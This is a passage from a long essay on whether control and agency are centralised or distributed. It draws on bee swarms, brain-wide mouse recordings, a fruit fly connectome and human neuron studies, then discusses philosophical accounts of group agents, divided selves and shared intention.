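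In *Control without Controllers* (2017), Benjamin Eisenreich, Rei Akaishi and Benjamin Hayden rejected the division between parts of the brain that control and parts that are controlled, as Zink and colleagues later did. They proposed that control emerges from simple rules for how the parts interact. One of their main examples was a swarm of bees.

### How a swarm settles on a tree

A honeybee swarm has several thousand workers, but only a few hundred of the oldest are scouts. Scouts dance for possible nest sites, and each dance recruits other scouts to inspect the site and dance for it too. Scouts also butt bees that are dancing for rival sites, while producing a vibration that lasts about a fifth of a second. Biologists call the butt and vibration together a stop signal. One stop signal seldom ends a dance at once, but each makes the dancer more likely to stop.

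The University of Bristol's *House-hunting honey bees shed light on how human brains come to a decision* describes how Thomas Seeley and his colleagues worked out which scouts butt which dancers to give the stop signal. They put two identical nest boxes on an island with no natural hollows, and marked scouts pink if they visited one box and yellow if they visited the other. While two swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts marked with the other colour and 24 from scouts marked with their own.

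A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters that scouts butt their rivals. Suppose 60 scouts are dancing for one tree and 40 for another. Butting silences the same number on each side, say 12, because that number depends on how often bees from opposite sides meet. That leaves 48 and 28. If new recruits then bring the total back to 100, joining each side in proportion to its remaining dancers, the split becomes 63 to 37, and after another round 67 to 33. If scouts butted all dancers alike, each side would lose the same fraction and the split would stay at 60 to 40. In its own, more realistic model, Seeley's group found that a swarm choosing between two equally good sites would remain permanently deadlocked unless scouts butted their rivals often enough.

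Once the scouts at one site reach a quorum, they start making a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight. Scouts then butt the dancers for both sites about equally, which helps bring everyone back to the cluster before it leaves.

The swarm is good evidence that a system can compare two options even if no part of it compares them. Badre explains in *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control* that no bee needs to know about both sites. The swarm also takes longer to decide when two sites attract similar support. People slow down too when their options conflict, and some psychologists attribute this to the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that, on their account, detects conflict and signals a need for more control. The swarm slows down without any such detector, so slowing down alone is not evidence that a brain has one.

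*Hive Minded* (2020) applied a model of neural firing rates to negative feedback in a hive and found strong similarities, including that very brief disturbances of the feedback made decisions faster and more accurate. This doesn't show that brains work like swarms, because the same equations can describe systems that differ in most other ways. A swarm makes only one kind of decision, which home to choose, and never has to decide whether it wants one. Each bee also has its own brain, which has its own means of control. *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* cites research in which bumblebees suppressed their reflex response to something harmful when the circumstances called for it, which the researchers described as centrally controlled. The analogy with swarms makes it credible that brains make distributed choices, but only recordings from brains can establish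 whether they do.

### One decision across the mouse brain

Until recently, neuroscientists usually recorded from a few areas they already suspected of making decisions, so they could easily miss others. The International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration, avoided this by spacing its electrodes over a grid. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports the recordings that 12 of its laboratories in Europe and the USA made from 139 mice. The electrodes reached 279 brain areas and picked up 621,733 units, each the activity of one neuron or of several that the equipment could not tell apart. Strict checks left 75,708 units that were clearly single neurons.

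Every mouse did the same task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the middle. The mouse got water if it was right, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait if it was wrong. The pattern varied from obvious to invisible. For stretches of about 50 trials, it was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other, and the mouse got no signal when the favoured side changed.

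The mice chose correctly on 81 per cent of trials. When the pattern was invisible, they were still right 59 per cent of the time, so they had learned something about which side was currently more likely to be correct. Always choosing the favoured side would have made them right about 80 per cent of the time.

Angelaki and colleagues focused on 201 areas with enough good recordings. They first tried to decode each aspect of the task, meaning to predict it from the activity in one area. They then tested whether more of the area's individual neurons responded to that aspect than expected by chance.

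| Aspect of the task | Areas where decoding worked | Areas with enough responsive neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | 40 | 19 |
| Choice, just before the wheel moved | 172 | 120 |
| Reward or error | 198 | 193 |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 | Not tested |

Signals about the pattern reached the visual areas within about 40 to 80 milliseconds and soon faded. Activity in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain built up later and also reflected the coming choice. Some of the strongest choice signals were in the midbrain, the hindbrain and the cerebellum, and those in many cortical areas were relatively weak, which should surprise anyone who expected a central executive in the frontal cortex.

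Although these signals were widespread, only about 4 per cent of neurons responded to the choice once Angelaki and colleagues had allowed for the pattern and the favoured side, and 0.5 per cent responded to the side of the pattern. An area could therefore appear in the table even if most of its neurons did not respond to the choice or the pattern's side. The reward signals are also ambiguous, because a mouse that receives water licks it up, and in many areas activity rose and fell in step with the licking, about ten times a second.

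### Why a readable choice may have been made elsewhere

Angelaki and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems serve a given behaviour. That seems right if "serve" includes preparing the body to act and keeping track of what it is about to do. It would be too strong as a claim about which systems make the choice, because a system can carry information about a choice without helping to make it.

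An area's activity can predict a mouse's choice even if the area responds only to the pattern. Mice chose the correct side on 81 per cent of trials, so the pattern's side alone would let researchers predict the choice about four times in five. The tests on single neurons reduce this problem by comparing trials that had the same pattern and the same favoured side but different choices. This is probably part of why the number of areas fell from 172 to 120, although such tests also miss weak signals spread over many neurons.

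The remaining areas may have received a copy of a choice made elsewhere. Brains routinely send copies of motor commands to sensory areas, so that an animal doesn't mistake the effects of its own movement for a change in the world. Angelaki and colleagues looked only at activity before the wheel moved. This excludes the feeling of the wheel moving, but a copy of the command can arrive before the movement does. They acknowledge that the choice signals may include such copies.

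Timing might help to distinguish the area where a choice signal starts from the areas that receive copies of it. Some of the earliest choice signals appeared almost simultaneously in the thalamus and several cortical areas, which counts somewhat against a single source. But the researchers timed each signal at the point where it reached 70 per cent of its maximum, so a signal that began early and grew slowly in one area could be timed as later than a signal that began late and grew fast in another.

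A more direct test is to silence an area and see whether the animal chooses differently. In several earlier studies, researchers silenced areas with clear decision signals and saw little change in behaviour. These results justify caution about inferring an area's role from decoded signals, but silencing can also mislead, because an area may normally contribute to a choice even if the animal can manage without it. When researchers silenced part of the parietal cortex in monkeys, the monkeys' decisions got worse and then recovered as other areas compensated.

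The mouse map therefore makes it unlikely that a decision stays within one small executive region until that region issues a command. The map is still compatible with a central executive that broadcasts its decision across the brain within a fraction of a second.

### A map of a fly's connections

A wiring diagram should help show which parts of a nervous system could direct which others. Bates, Phelps and colleagues published one for an adult fruit fly in June 2026, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. A connectome is a map of neurons and the synapses that connect them. Earlier maps of the fly's brain and its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, came from different animals. Bates and colleagues cut the brain and cord of a single female into 7,010 sections, photographed them with an electron microscope and used software to reconstruct about 160,000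 neurons. A team of 155 people spent about three and a half years correcting the software's mistakes.

They devised a measure called influence to estimate how strongly one neuron could affect another. They imagined feeding a steady signal into the first neuron and letting it spread. Each neuron that receives the signal adds up its inputs, weighting each input by its share of the synapses on that neuron.

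Suppose neuron A supplies 30 of the 100 input synapses on neuron B, and B supplies 20 of the 50 on neuron C. A signal of 1 in A produces 0.3 in B and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 in C. If A also supplies 5 of C's synapses directly, that adds 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1, for a total of 0.22. Bates and colleagues take the logarithm of this total to get an influence score. If each connection along a path passes on a tenth of the signal, the signal falls to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 over three connections, and the logarithms are −1, −2 and −3. Each extra connection lowers the score by the same amount, so the score measures distance through the network. They calculated it for about 24 billion pairs of neurons.

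They began with the effector neurons, which drive muscles, release hormones or act on internal organs. In almost every part of the body, the strongest influence on these neurons came from sensors in the same part. For example, the neurons that move the throat are influenced most by sensors in the throat. When the throat moves, these sensors respond, and their signals affect the next movement. Weaker connections from farther away adjust this loop. Sensors in the crop, where a fly stores food, could slow its swallowing as the crop fills.

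A fly may use such a loop when it lands on a wall. As the wall looms, a neuron running down from the brain could make the legs extend. Sensors in the legs connect to a second neuron, which runs up to the brain and can inhibit the first. The legs would then stop extending when they touch the wall, without the fly having to decide to stop them.

Bates and colleagues counted 1,316 descending neurons, which run from the brain to the nerve cord, and 1,849 ascending neurons, which run the other way. The descending neurons outnumber the 1,031 effector neurons in their analysis. Most descending neurons influence several parts of the body, and many have close relatives with slightly different connections. In what Bates and colleagues call the classical theory, a central executive in the brain selects an action and sends a command down to circuits that carry it out, which might need only a few descending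 neurons.

This is a good argument against a brain that sends down only a short list of simple orders, but a poor one against a central executive, which could send its orders through a thousand channels. The pattern of connections is more informative. Bates and colleagues sorted the ascending and descending neurons by their connections and found groups that seem to serve walking, feeding, escape and other behaviours. The groups also affect one another directly. A touch that signals danger could stiffen the legs and suppress walking through one circuit, much as one layer of a Brooks robot overrides another.

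The central complex handles navigation, and the mushroom body is important for learning, especially about smells. These two regions looked different because they have little influence on effector neurons. Bates and colleagues propose that they supervise the other circuits. For example, a cell in the mushroom body can inhibit a neuron that makes the fly walk backwards from something unpleasant. If the cell learns to respond to smells that the fly associates with safety, those smells will stop the fly from retreating. In the central complex, certain cells compare the direction the fly is facing with the direction it is trying to go, and connect to neurons that steer its flight.

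Their low influence scores are weak support for this proposal, because influence measures distance and a central executive would also be several steps away from the muscles. The better evidence is that both regions strongly influence only a few of the ascending and descending neurons, and the ones influenced by the mushroom body mainly concern walking and steering. Damage to these regions also has limited and specific effects. A fly that loses part of its central complex can still act. This fits a supervisor with a narrow job much better than an executive in charge of everything.

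### What the wiring leaves out

Bates and colleagues warn that their scores are "no substitute for experiments". The influence measure treats excitatory and inhibitory connections alike, so a neuron that drives a leg and a neuron that blocks it can get the same score. It also treats every neuron as simply adding up its inputs, whereas a real neuron may ignore a weak input. The scores also don't show when the fly uses a particular synapse. A hungry fly and a frightened fly might send signals through different parts of the same wiring.

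Some of the map is provisional. Bates and colleagues had identified the neurons on both sides of only 18 per cent of the synapses they detected. Researchers already knew what 9.3 per cent of the ascending and descending neurons do, and they inferred the labels on the other groups from their connections. The map also comes from a single fly, which had turned right 70 per cent of the time in a maze with repeated choices between left and right, a stronger bias than nearly all other flies show. Her wiring may explain this bias, but to find out, researchers would have to compare her with other flies and then alter the suspected circuit to see whether the bias changed.

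A wiring diagram can show that many routes from sensing to acting bypass the supposed executive, but not which route settled a particular choice. To find that out, researchers need to record from the neurons while the animal chooses and then interfere with them. Fly researchers can now use the wiring diagram to pick which neurons to target, and that may be its main value for this question.

### The case for hierarchy

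Flies do not plan years ahead as humans do, so the human frontal lobes may do something that has no equivalent in a fly's nervous system. Badre, who studies the frontal lobes, thinks that Eisenreich and colleagues underrate the evidence for brain networks that specialise in control.

The strongest candidate for a single controller is what John Duncan calls the multiple demand system, a set of areas mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes. In one experiment, people in a scanner did easy and hard versions of many tasks, some with words and others with spatial patterns. The same areas became more active during the hard versions of every task. Badre finds this more persuasive than most arguments for one controller, which rely on failing to find a difference between kinds of control. But he also reports strong evidence that the system consists of at least two networks, although nobody has established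 what each one does. Damage to one network weakens coordination within it but leaves coordination within the other intact.

Badre argues that control within these networks is hierarchical. He describes an experiment in which children and adults learned to press a left-hand or right-hand button for different cartoon characters. Before using this rule, they had to look through all the pictures, pressing the right-hand button each time to move on. Children slowed down more than adults at characters that would later need the left-hand button. They had learned the rule well, but had more trouble holding it back until it applied. Using it properly takes two levels of control, one to determine which task applies now and another to choose the button.

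Studies using brain scans, magnetic stimulation and patients with brain damage link more abstract control to areas farther forward in the frontal lobes. Because stimulation and damage change how the brain works, they provide better evidence about causes than decoding does. *Integrative frontal-parietal dynamics supporting cognitive control* discusses theories in which the areas at the very front are "apex controllers" that coordinate activity across the brain under one goal. An apex controller that settled the goal by itself would be a central executive. The article leaves open where and how the brain combines plans with perception.

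A hierarchy can also do without an executive, as Badre's account of the basal ganglia illustrates. The basal ganglia form loops with the frontal cortex and select a movement in roughly four steps:

1. Cells in the premotor cortex represent possible movements, but too weakly to start one, because the basal ganglia are inhibiting the thalamus, which would otherwise boost them.
2. The same cells send signals to the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives input from most of the cortex.
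3. With the help of dopamine, cells in the striatum have learned which movements worked well in which circumstances.
4. If a movement has a good record in the present circumstances, they release the thalamus from inhibition, and the movement goes ahead.

The basal ganglia thus work like a gate. Similar loops may control which goals enter working memory and when those goals affect behaviour. A goal held by one loop can then bias the loop below it, so a guitarist who has decided to leave space for the singer is more likely to play a quiet chord than a loud one. If past results also determine which goal gets through the top gate, no part of the hierarchy needs to understand the whole choice. That would explain familiar goals better than new ones, since someone thinking of giving up music for nursing has no past results from making that change.

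A separate network stops actions that have already started. It includes parts of the frontal cortex and the subthalamic nucleus, which can quickly increase inhibition of the thalamus. When researchers used light to activate cells in this nucleus in mice, the mice stopped licking. When they suppressed the nucleus, a surprise that normally interrupts licking no longer did. This is some of the best evidence for supervision in any brain, because switching the suspected cause on and off changed the behaviour as predicted. But the network isn't an executive, because it stops actions without choosing which ones to take.

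Eisenreich and colleagues argue, more radically, that no group of neurons has the job of representing a goal or directing action towards it. Badre calls this the strong version of the thesis. They point out that neurons in the frontal lobes respond to combinations of things, such as a particular colour under a particular rule. Badre replies that such neurons could still represent goals, and that the strong version has little positive evidence. He could now also cite the fly connectome, in which the cells that compare a fly's heading with its intended direction seem to be part of a system for pursuing goals, even though the rest of the nervous system is highly distributed. The mechanism claim is compatible with such a system, because it is only the claim that no one part directs all the others.

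### Which regions count as controllers

Researchers who believe in specialised controllers still disagree about where they are. According to *Developmental increases in white matter network controllability support a growing diversity of brain dynamics*, influential models have located control in the prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate, the parietal cortex and the brainstem, while other researchers regard it as very broadly distributed. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of cognitive control*, compare the competing approaches and propose a mathematical theory in which control is a matter of degree and regions that earlier researchers had neglected have some of it.

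If they are right, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a region is a controller. People who defend or attack the central executive will have to specify how much directing one part must do to qualify, and what they mean by control. In the mathematics of networks, a region has control to the extent that changing its activity would push the whole network into a different state. The place where an epileptic seizure starts has a great deal of control in this sense, but nobody would call it the part of the brain that decides what to do. Badre therefore asks whether this kind of control applies to what a person is trying to achieve or only to the state of the brain.

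### Chasing two prey at once

*Neural basis of compositional control* (Chericoni, Fine and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports the most direct recent search for such a controller in people. The researchers recorded single neurons in 19 patients who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epilepsy. The senior author, Hayden, had earlier co-written *Control without Controllers*.

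The patients played a video game in which they used a joystick to chase fleeing squares worth different numbers of points. With two squares on the screen, players did not simply pick one. Chericoni and colleagues describe each moment's movement as a mixture:

u = w × u₁ + (1 − w) × u₂

Here u₁ is the joystick push that would best catch the more valuable square, u₂ is the push that would best catch the other, and w is the weight on the first. If u₁ is 10 units to the right, u₂ is 10 units upward and w is 0.7, the player pushes 7 units right and 3 units up. Each square has its own simple controller, and a "meta-controller" sets the weight. This model described the players' behaviour better than one in which they always chased one square at a time. Players spent roughly two fifths of the time chasing a mixture of both. Patients and 50 healthy volunteers played similarly.

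The researchers then looked at moments when a player switched from one square to the other. Some neurons in the anterior cingulate became steadily more active before a switch. In the last tenth of a second before it, part of this rise remained after the researchers had allowed for the distances to the squares and other predictors of switching. Neurons in the hippocampus, best known for its role in memory, gave an earlier signal that faded before the switch. The orbitofrontal cortex seemed to register the new target only after the switch. Chericoni and colleagues conclude that the cingulate acts as the meta-controller, the hippocampus keeps track of the current strategy and the orbitofrontal cortex supplies information about value.

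If this account of the cingulate is right, the region sets how much each goal counts, rather than only stopping or starting an action that another region has chosen. That is close to what a central executive would do in this game, so it would be a serious problem for the mechanism claim, at least for decisions of this kind.

The evidence for a meta-controller is weaker than the name suggests. The term mainly refers to whatever changes w in the equation, and competition between the two simple controllers could also change it. Chericoni and colleagues think the cingulate signals favour a distinct controller, but they only recorded activity, so the cingulate may be changing the weight or following a change that began elsewhere. They compared only three regions because too few patients had electrodes in any other, and they expect parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex to matter as well.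 Their estimates of w are also rough. In simulations where they knew the true value, its average correlation with the estimates was 0.57.

One of their own results illustrates that a neuron's response is poor evidence of its function. About 17 per cent of the neurons they recorded in the cingulate followed w in a simple way, compared with about 40 per cent in the orbitofrontal cortex, which they think plays the smallest part in switching. Their case for the cingulate rests on timing rather than on the number of responsive neurons.

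Stimulating the cingulate during the game would be a better test. If a weak pulse made players switch more often while the squares' distances and points stayed the same, the cingulate would have some influence over the weight. If pulses in several other regions had the same effect, many parts of the brain would seem to set the weight together. There would be good reason to call the cingulate the executive for this game only if it could change the weight by itself and the other regions could change the weight only through it.

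## 2011 onward: groups, parts of persons and the right unit of agency

Even if the cingulate sets how much each square counts, most people would say that the player, not the cingulate, chased the squares. But people also say that part of them wanted to stay in bed, or that a company has decided to close a factory. If some of these remarks are literally true, then a person is not the only thing that can intend or choose, and the unit claim is true. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that such remarks can be literally true of companies and committees, and others have defended a similar view about parts of people. Whether they are right depends on what a thing must be like to have intentions.

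### Prediction, unity and answerability

On Dennett's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is appropriate to ascribe mental states to something when doing so leads to successful predictions. Someone playing chess against a computer can't follow its calculations, but she can assume it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, so she expects it to take an undefended queen. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. Most defenders of the standard causal theory disagree. They think a thing has desires only if it has internal states that represent what it wants, however well anyone can predict its behaviour.

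In *The Bounds of Agency*, the philosopher Carol Rovane (1997) set a stricter test, arguing that a person exists wherever there is a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within a point of view. This means trying to resolve conflicts among one's beliefs, accept what follows from them, and do what seems best in light of everything one thinks. People often fail at this, but someone who criticises herself for a contradiction still has the commitment. Since the test includes no condition about human bodies, Rovane concluded that many human beings could together make up one person, and that one human being could contain several persons.

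A third test is whether others can hold the thing to account. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), which draws on Korsgaard and Velleman, emphasises an agent's relations to those it is accountable to. Such an agent can give reasons when asked, and people can sensibly accept its promises or resent its conduct. This test overlaps with Rovane's. In *Why do individuals matter?* (2006), Rovane says persons are distinctive because they can argue, criticise one another and exchange promises, which takes rationality. The chess computer fails both of these tests and passes only Dennett's. But some things may pass one and fail the other. A company whose departments pursue contradictory plans may have little rational unity and still have to answer for a contract.

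### The evening and the morning after

Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, tries to explain why people plan to avoid something, do it when the time comes and regret it afterwards. Economists usually assume that people discount future rewards exponentially, so that each day of delay takes away the same proportion of the value that remains. Ainslie, a psychiatrist, points out that the choices of animals and people in experiments fit a hyperbolic curve better. A common version is:

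value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose a man values a few extra drinks at 60 and a clear head the next day at 100, and his k is 1, with the delay measured in days.

| When he considers the choice | Extra drinks | Clear head |
|---|---|---|
| Five days before | 60 ÷ 6 = 10 | 100 ÷ 7 = 14.3 |
| One day before | 60 ÷ 2 = 30 | 100 ÷ 3 = 33.3 |
| Half a day before | 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 | 100 ÷ 2.5 = 40 |
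| With the drinks in front of him | 60 ÷ 1 = 60 | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 |

All week he plans to stop early. Twelve hours beforehand he values the drinks and the clear head equally, and by the evening he prefers the drinks, though he has learned nothing new about either. With exponential discounting he would not change his mind. If each day of delay reduced an option's value by a third, the drinks would be worth 60 and the clear head 66.7 in the evening, and 40 and 44.4 the day before. The clear head would always be worth more, by the same ratio.

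Ainslie describes the result of hyperbolic discounting as limited warfare among successive motivational states. In the morning, the man has to plan against what he will prefer in the evening, perhaps by leaving his wallet at home. He can also use willpower, which Ainslie explains as grouping choices. Suppose the man expects to do on the next three nights whatever he does tonight. He then compares four nights of drinking, worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125, with four clear heads, worth 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3. The clear heads are worth slightly more, though tonight's drinks are no less tempting. Grouping would not change the choice of someone who discounted exponentially, because both totals would grow in the same proportion.

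Grouping works only while the man believes in it. If he drinks tonight, he has less reason to expect to hold out tomorrow, and so less to lose by giving in again. Ainslie compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player may cooperate only as long as he expects the other to. He thinks the will is a bargain of this kind. A review of his book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this will as "neither a mysterious organ nor an idle cog". In this account, the ego also emerges from an internal marketplace, as prices do when nobody sets them. Ainslie adds that this kind of self-control can become compulsive. The man might refuse a toast at his daughter's wedding for fear that one glass would end the bargain.

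### Two best judgements at once

The man with the drinks may think, while pouring, that he ought to stop. Philosophers use the term akrasia, or weakness of will, for acting against one's own judgement about what is best. Akrasia is puzzling because many of them also think that people always act on such a judgement. Davidson proposed that an akratic person acts on some reason while judging that the reasons as a whole favour something else. Sebo, in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, proposes instead that a person can make two judgements about what is best at the same time.

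Sebo imagines someone who values work slightly more than family while at work, and family slightly more at home. Sebo describes this person as having a work self and a family self, which have to compromise like members of a household. They do so by thinking of "me as a person", who values work and family equally. Sebo compares this kind of average to a centre of gravity, adapting Dennett's image. One morning the family self would rather leave for work at ten, although the person as a whole has most reason to leave at nine. Leaving at ten would follow the current self's best judgement but go against the person's, and Sebo counts this as akrasia.

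Sebo thinks this explains why akrasia is so confusing from the inside. People assume that the person as a whole is acting, and can't understand why they are doing what they judge to be worse. In his view, the current self is acting, and the person as a whole is a "mere abstraction". Akrasia therefore need not be irrational, though it may be selfish towards one's other selves. Those other selves can defend themselves in advance, for example by asking a friend to take away the car keys.

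This describes a familiar experience well, but I don't think the person as a whole is an abstraction, even though the average of the two sets of priorities is. The human being who leaves the house late has the same memories, mortgage and employer in both moods. Sebo says in a note that talk of a work self and a family self leaves open whether anyone really has more than one self. If so, we can say more simply that one person's priorities shift with his surroundings.

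### Do the parts choose?

Explaining a person's choice by the choice of an interest or a self inside them may repeat the regress that Ryle found in acts of will. Ainslie himself raises a similar objection to psychologists who explain willpower as a kind of muscle, asking on what basis the muscle picks a side. He adds that even a homunculus in charge of the muscle would not explain why someone's strength holds out against overeating but fails against smoking.

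Ainslie's own theory partly escapes the objection. A preference that rises along a curve is, like one of Minsky's agents, much simpler than a person, and a marketplace can work without a manager. But to strike a bargain in the evening, someone has to remember last night, predict tomorrow and recognise that a glass of wine counts as a drink. The man does all this with the same memory and understanding he used in the morning. I think the simple parts explain why his preference reverses, but that the parties to the bargain are the whole man at different times.

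By Dennett's test, the evening interest looks a little like an agent, because ascribing a desire for drink to it predicts the evening better than relying on the man's resolutions does. But ascribing the same desire to the man himself predicts the evening equally well. Rovane's test requires a separate commitment to rational unity within the part, and the man shows no sign of one, since he doesn't treat last night's beliefs as somebody else's. A split-brain patient whose hemispheres name different careers is a more serious candidate. The evening interest also fails the test of answerability, because only the man can answer for what it does.

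List and Pettit reject the idea of separate agents in one human being, calling it "little short of comic" to suppose that everyone contains several autonomous voices. Korsgaard's argument from having only one body supports the same conclusion. Rovane replies that having one body requires coordinated perception and movement, which other animals also have, but not a single set of projects. She seems right that one body could contain several agents. But ordinary weakness of will is a poor example, because the person usually regards both sides of the conflict as their own. Ainslie (2012) concedes in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* that people experience themselves as basically unitary.

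### Fixing a ship's position

Groups of people do not raise the regress in the same way, because nobody doubts that their members can think. It is less clear whether a group does any thinking that its members don't. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins examined this question by studying the navigation team of a US Navy ship.

Near land, the team worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported their bearings by telephone to a recorder, who wrote them in a log. A plotter then drew a line on the chart for each bearing. Two lines will usually cross somewhere even if one is wrong, so the team took three. If the lines formed a small triangle, the ship was probably there, but a large triangle meant somebody had made a mistake.

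The sailors with the sighting instruments took bearings, and the plotter worked out the ship's position from numbers that other people read out. When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the team had to correct every bearing by adding several numbers by hand. After a few dozen bearings, they had settled into an efficient way of dividing the arithmetic that nobody had planned. Hutchins concluded that the team's cognitive abilities differed from those of its members.

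An officer could predict the team's reports by supposing that it wanted to know where the ship was. The team also had some rational unity, because its members treated a large triangle as an error to correct. But this unity extended only to the ship's position; the team had no view about where the ship should go. If the ship ran aground, the navy would question the captain and the navigator, not the team as a separate party. Hutchins gives good evidence of distributed control in a group, but the team is at best a very limited agent.

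### A decision that most members oppose

A group that has to defend its decisions needs more unity than this, and List and Pettit argue that it can't get that unity just by copying its members' views. Suppose three musicians run a small festival and have agreed to hire a hall only if it is large enough (p) and they can afford it (q).

| | Large enough (p) | Affordable (q) | Both (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
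| Guitarist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bassist | Yes | No | No |
| Drummer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each musician's views are consistent. But if the festival adopts the majority view on every question, it accepts that the hall is large enough and that the hall is affordable, but denies that the hall is both. The festival then can't give the hall's owner a coherent reason for turning it down.

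They could vote only on p and q and accept whatever follows, in which case they would hire the hall, although two of the three members think they shouldn't. Or they could vote only on the conclusion, turn the hall down and give up p or q, although two of the three accept each of them. Either way, if the festival has consistent views on all three questions, it must hold at least one view that most of its members reject.

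Pettit gave a legal version of the problem in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). Three judges must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced the appellant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, though a majority rejects each ground.

List and Pettit also proved that other voting rules have the same problem. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent group views if it meets three conditions: it works for every consistent combination of individual views, it gives all members equal weight, and it settles every proposition in the same way, using only the members' views on that proposition. They conclude that, to stay rational, a group must be able to form views of its own. They do not mean that the group has a separate soul, since the members'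 views still determine the group's, though not one proposition at a time.

This is a strong argument that a group's view can differ from the majority's. It is less clear that a rule for combining votes amounts to a mind. Members can manipulate such a rule. The bassist, who opposes hiring the hall because of its cost, could falsely vote that it is too small. A majority would then reject p and the festival would not hire the hall. The real explanation would be the bassist's intention, not the festival's opinion about the size of the hall.

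*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tested the idea on a real court. If premises that only a minority of judges supported carried as much precedential force as rationales that a majority supported, that would suggest that the court has a mind of its own. The study found no discontinuity between the group's attitudes and those of its members. This counts against using such cases in social science as proof of group minds. The finding doesn't affect the logical point, since the festival still can't follow the majority on all three questions without contradicting itself.

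Rovane goes further than List and Pettit. In one of her examples, a philosophy department must set the requirements for its doctoral students. If its members simply vote, the only reason they can give a student is that the vote went that way. They might instead pool everything they think about the curriculum and work out together what it supports. Rovane holds that the department is then an agent in its own right, and that these thoughts belong to its point of view. On her account, each professor's remaining projects belong to an agent slightly smaller than a human being.

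I find this last step hard to accept. A professor who dislikes the new curriculum and is considering a job elsewhere has to weigh her opinion of the curriculum against her salary and her children's schooling. She needs the thoughts she contributed to the department to make this decision, so they are still part of her own point of view.

### Intending to play a duet

Bratman, whose theory of individual planning came up earlier, thinks people can act together without forming a group agent at all. According to *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, the aim is to account for activities such as holding a conversation or building a boat together using only ideas that already apply to individual planning. On Bratman's account, two guitarists share an intention to play a duet if, roughly:

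1. Each intends that they play it together.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and with detailed plans that fit together.
3. Each believes that they will succeed if both keep their intentions, and each keeps the intention partly because the other does.
4. All of this is out in the open between them.
5. They respond to each other as they play.

The second condition excludes force. In one of Bratman's examples, a gangster intends that he and another man go to New York together, and plans to do this by locking the man in the boot of his car. They may both get there, but they do not share an intention. The guitarists, however, can share an intention even if one wants the money and the other loves the tune, as long as they don't plan to play it in different keys.

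Some critics object that people can intend only what is up to them, and a duet is not up to either guitarist alone. Bratman answers that one guitarist can intend the duet if she can reasonably expect the other to go along. This seems right, since people often make plans that depend on what others will predictably do.

Bratman offers sufficient conditions for acting together. If they are correct, two people can share an intention without forming a further agent, though some groups might still be agents. The festival is a better candidate than the duo because it can have debts and policies that outlast its founders. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's experimental work on how people came to coordinate their intentions. Spiegel asks in the subtitle whether groups really exist.

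### Two brains in step

Players who perform well together sometimes feel that they have merged. In *Team Flow Is a Unique Brain State Associated with Enhanced Information Integration*, Shehata, Cheng and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of this in the brain by recording pairs of people as they played a music game on a tablet. Notes slid down four lanes towards a tapping area, and each player had to tap the notes in two of the lanes at the right moment.

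The researchers recruited 78 people. They excluded those who missed more than ten notes in a test, and those who preferred playing alone or behind a board to playing openly as a team. Fifteen people provided data in the main experiment. Five of them played in two pairs, which made ten pairs in all. Nearly every pair played six songs in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Music | Partner's successful taps |
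|---|---|---|
| Team flow | Original | Visible |
| Team only | Reversed and shuffled | Visible |
| Flow only | Original | Hidden |

For each song, pairs had the same notes to tap in all three conditions and performed equally well in each, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results, though they might in the arithmetic studies of flow. Players reported less flow with the shuffled music and less teamwork when they couldn't see each other. Shehata and colleagues also played irrelevant beeps during the game. The brain's response to the beeps averaged 0.29 with the shuffled music, 0.19 for team flow and 0.17 for flow only, which suggests that players were more absorbed when the music wasn't shuffled.

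Fast brain waves in the left middle temporal cortex were strongest during team flow. The partners' brain waves were also slightly more synchronized in team flow than in the other conditions. The average difference was about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two waves always stay the same fraction of a cycle apart. This difference disappeared when the researchers compared players with randomly chosen people instead of their real partners.

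This is a small effect in a small group of people whom the researchers had selected for liking teamwork. None of the six questions about flow asked whether players had lost awareness of themselves. The comparison with random partners suggests that playing the same kind of game is not enough to produce the effect. But real partners also heard the same music at the same moment and, in team flow, saw the same flashes when either of them hit a note. Their brain activity might have synchronized because they were responding to the same events.

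Even if each player's brain was influencing the other's, synchrony would not make them one agent, because it is only a relation between the timing of two processes. Two boxers might follow each other's movements closely enough for their brains to synchronise, although each intends to beat the other. A committee that works by email for a fortnight may show no synchrony, yet have a policy and be able to defend it. Shehata and colleagues likewise decline to conclude that their players had a "team consciousness".

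In the pilot study *Prefrontal Inter-brain Synchronization Reflects Convergence and Divergence of Flow Dynamics*, students worked in groups for an hour and later watched a video of the session, rating their own flow for each two-minute segment. The researchers compared the synchrony between two students' brains with how similarly their flow had risen and fallen. This comparison treats flow as belonging to each student rather than to a single group mind.

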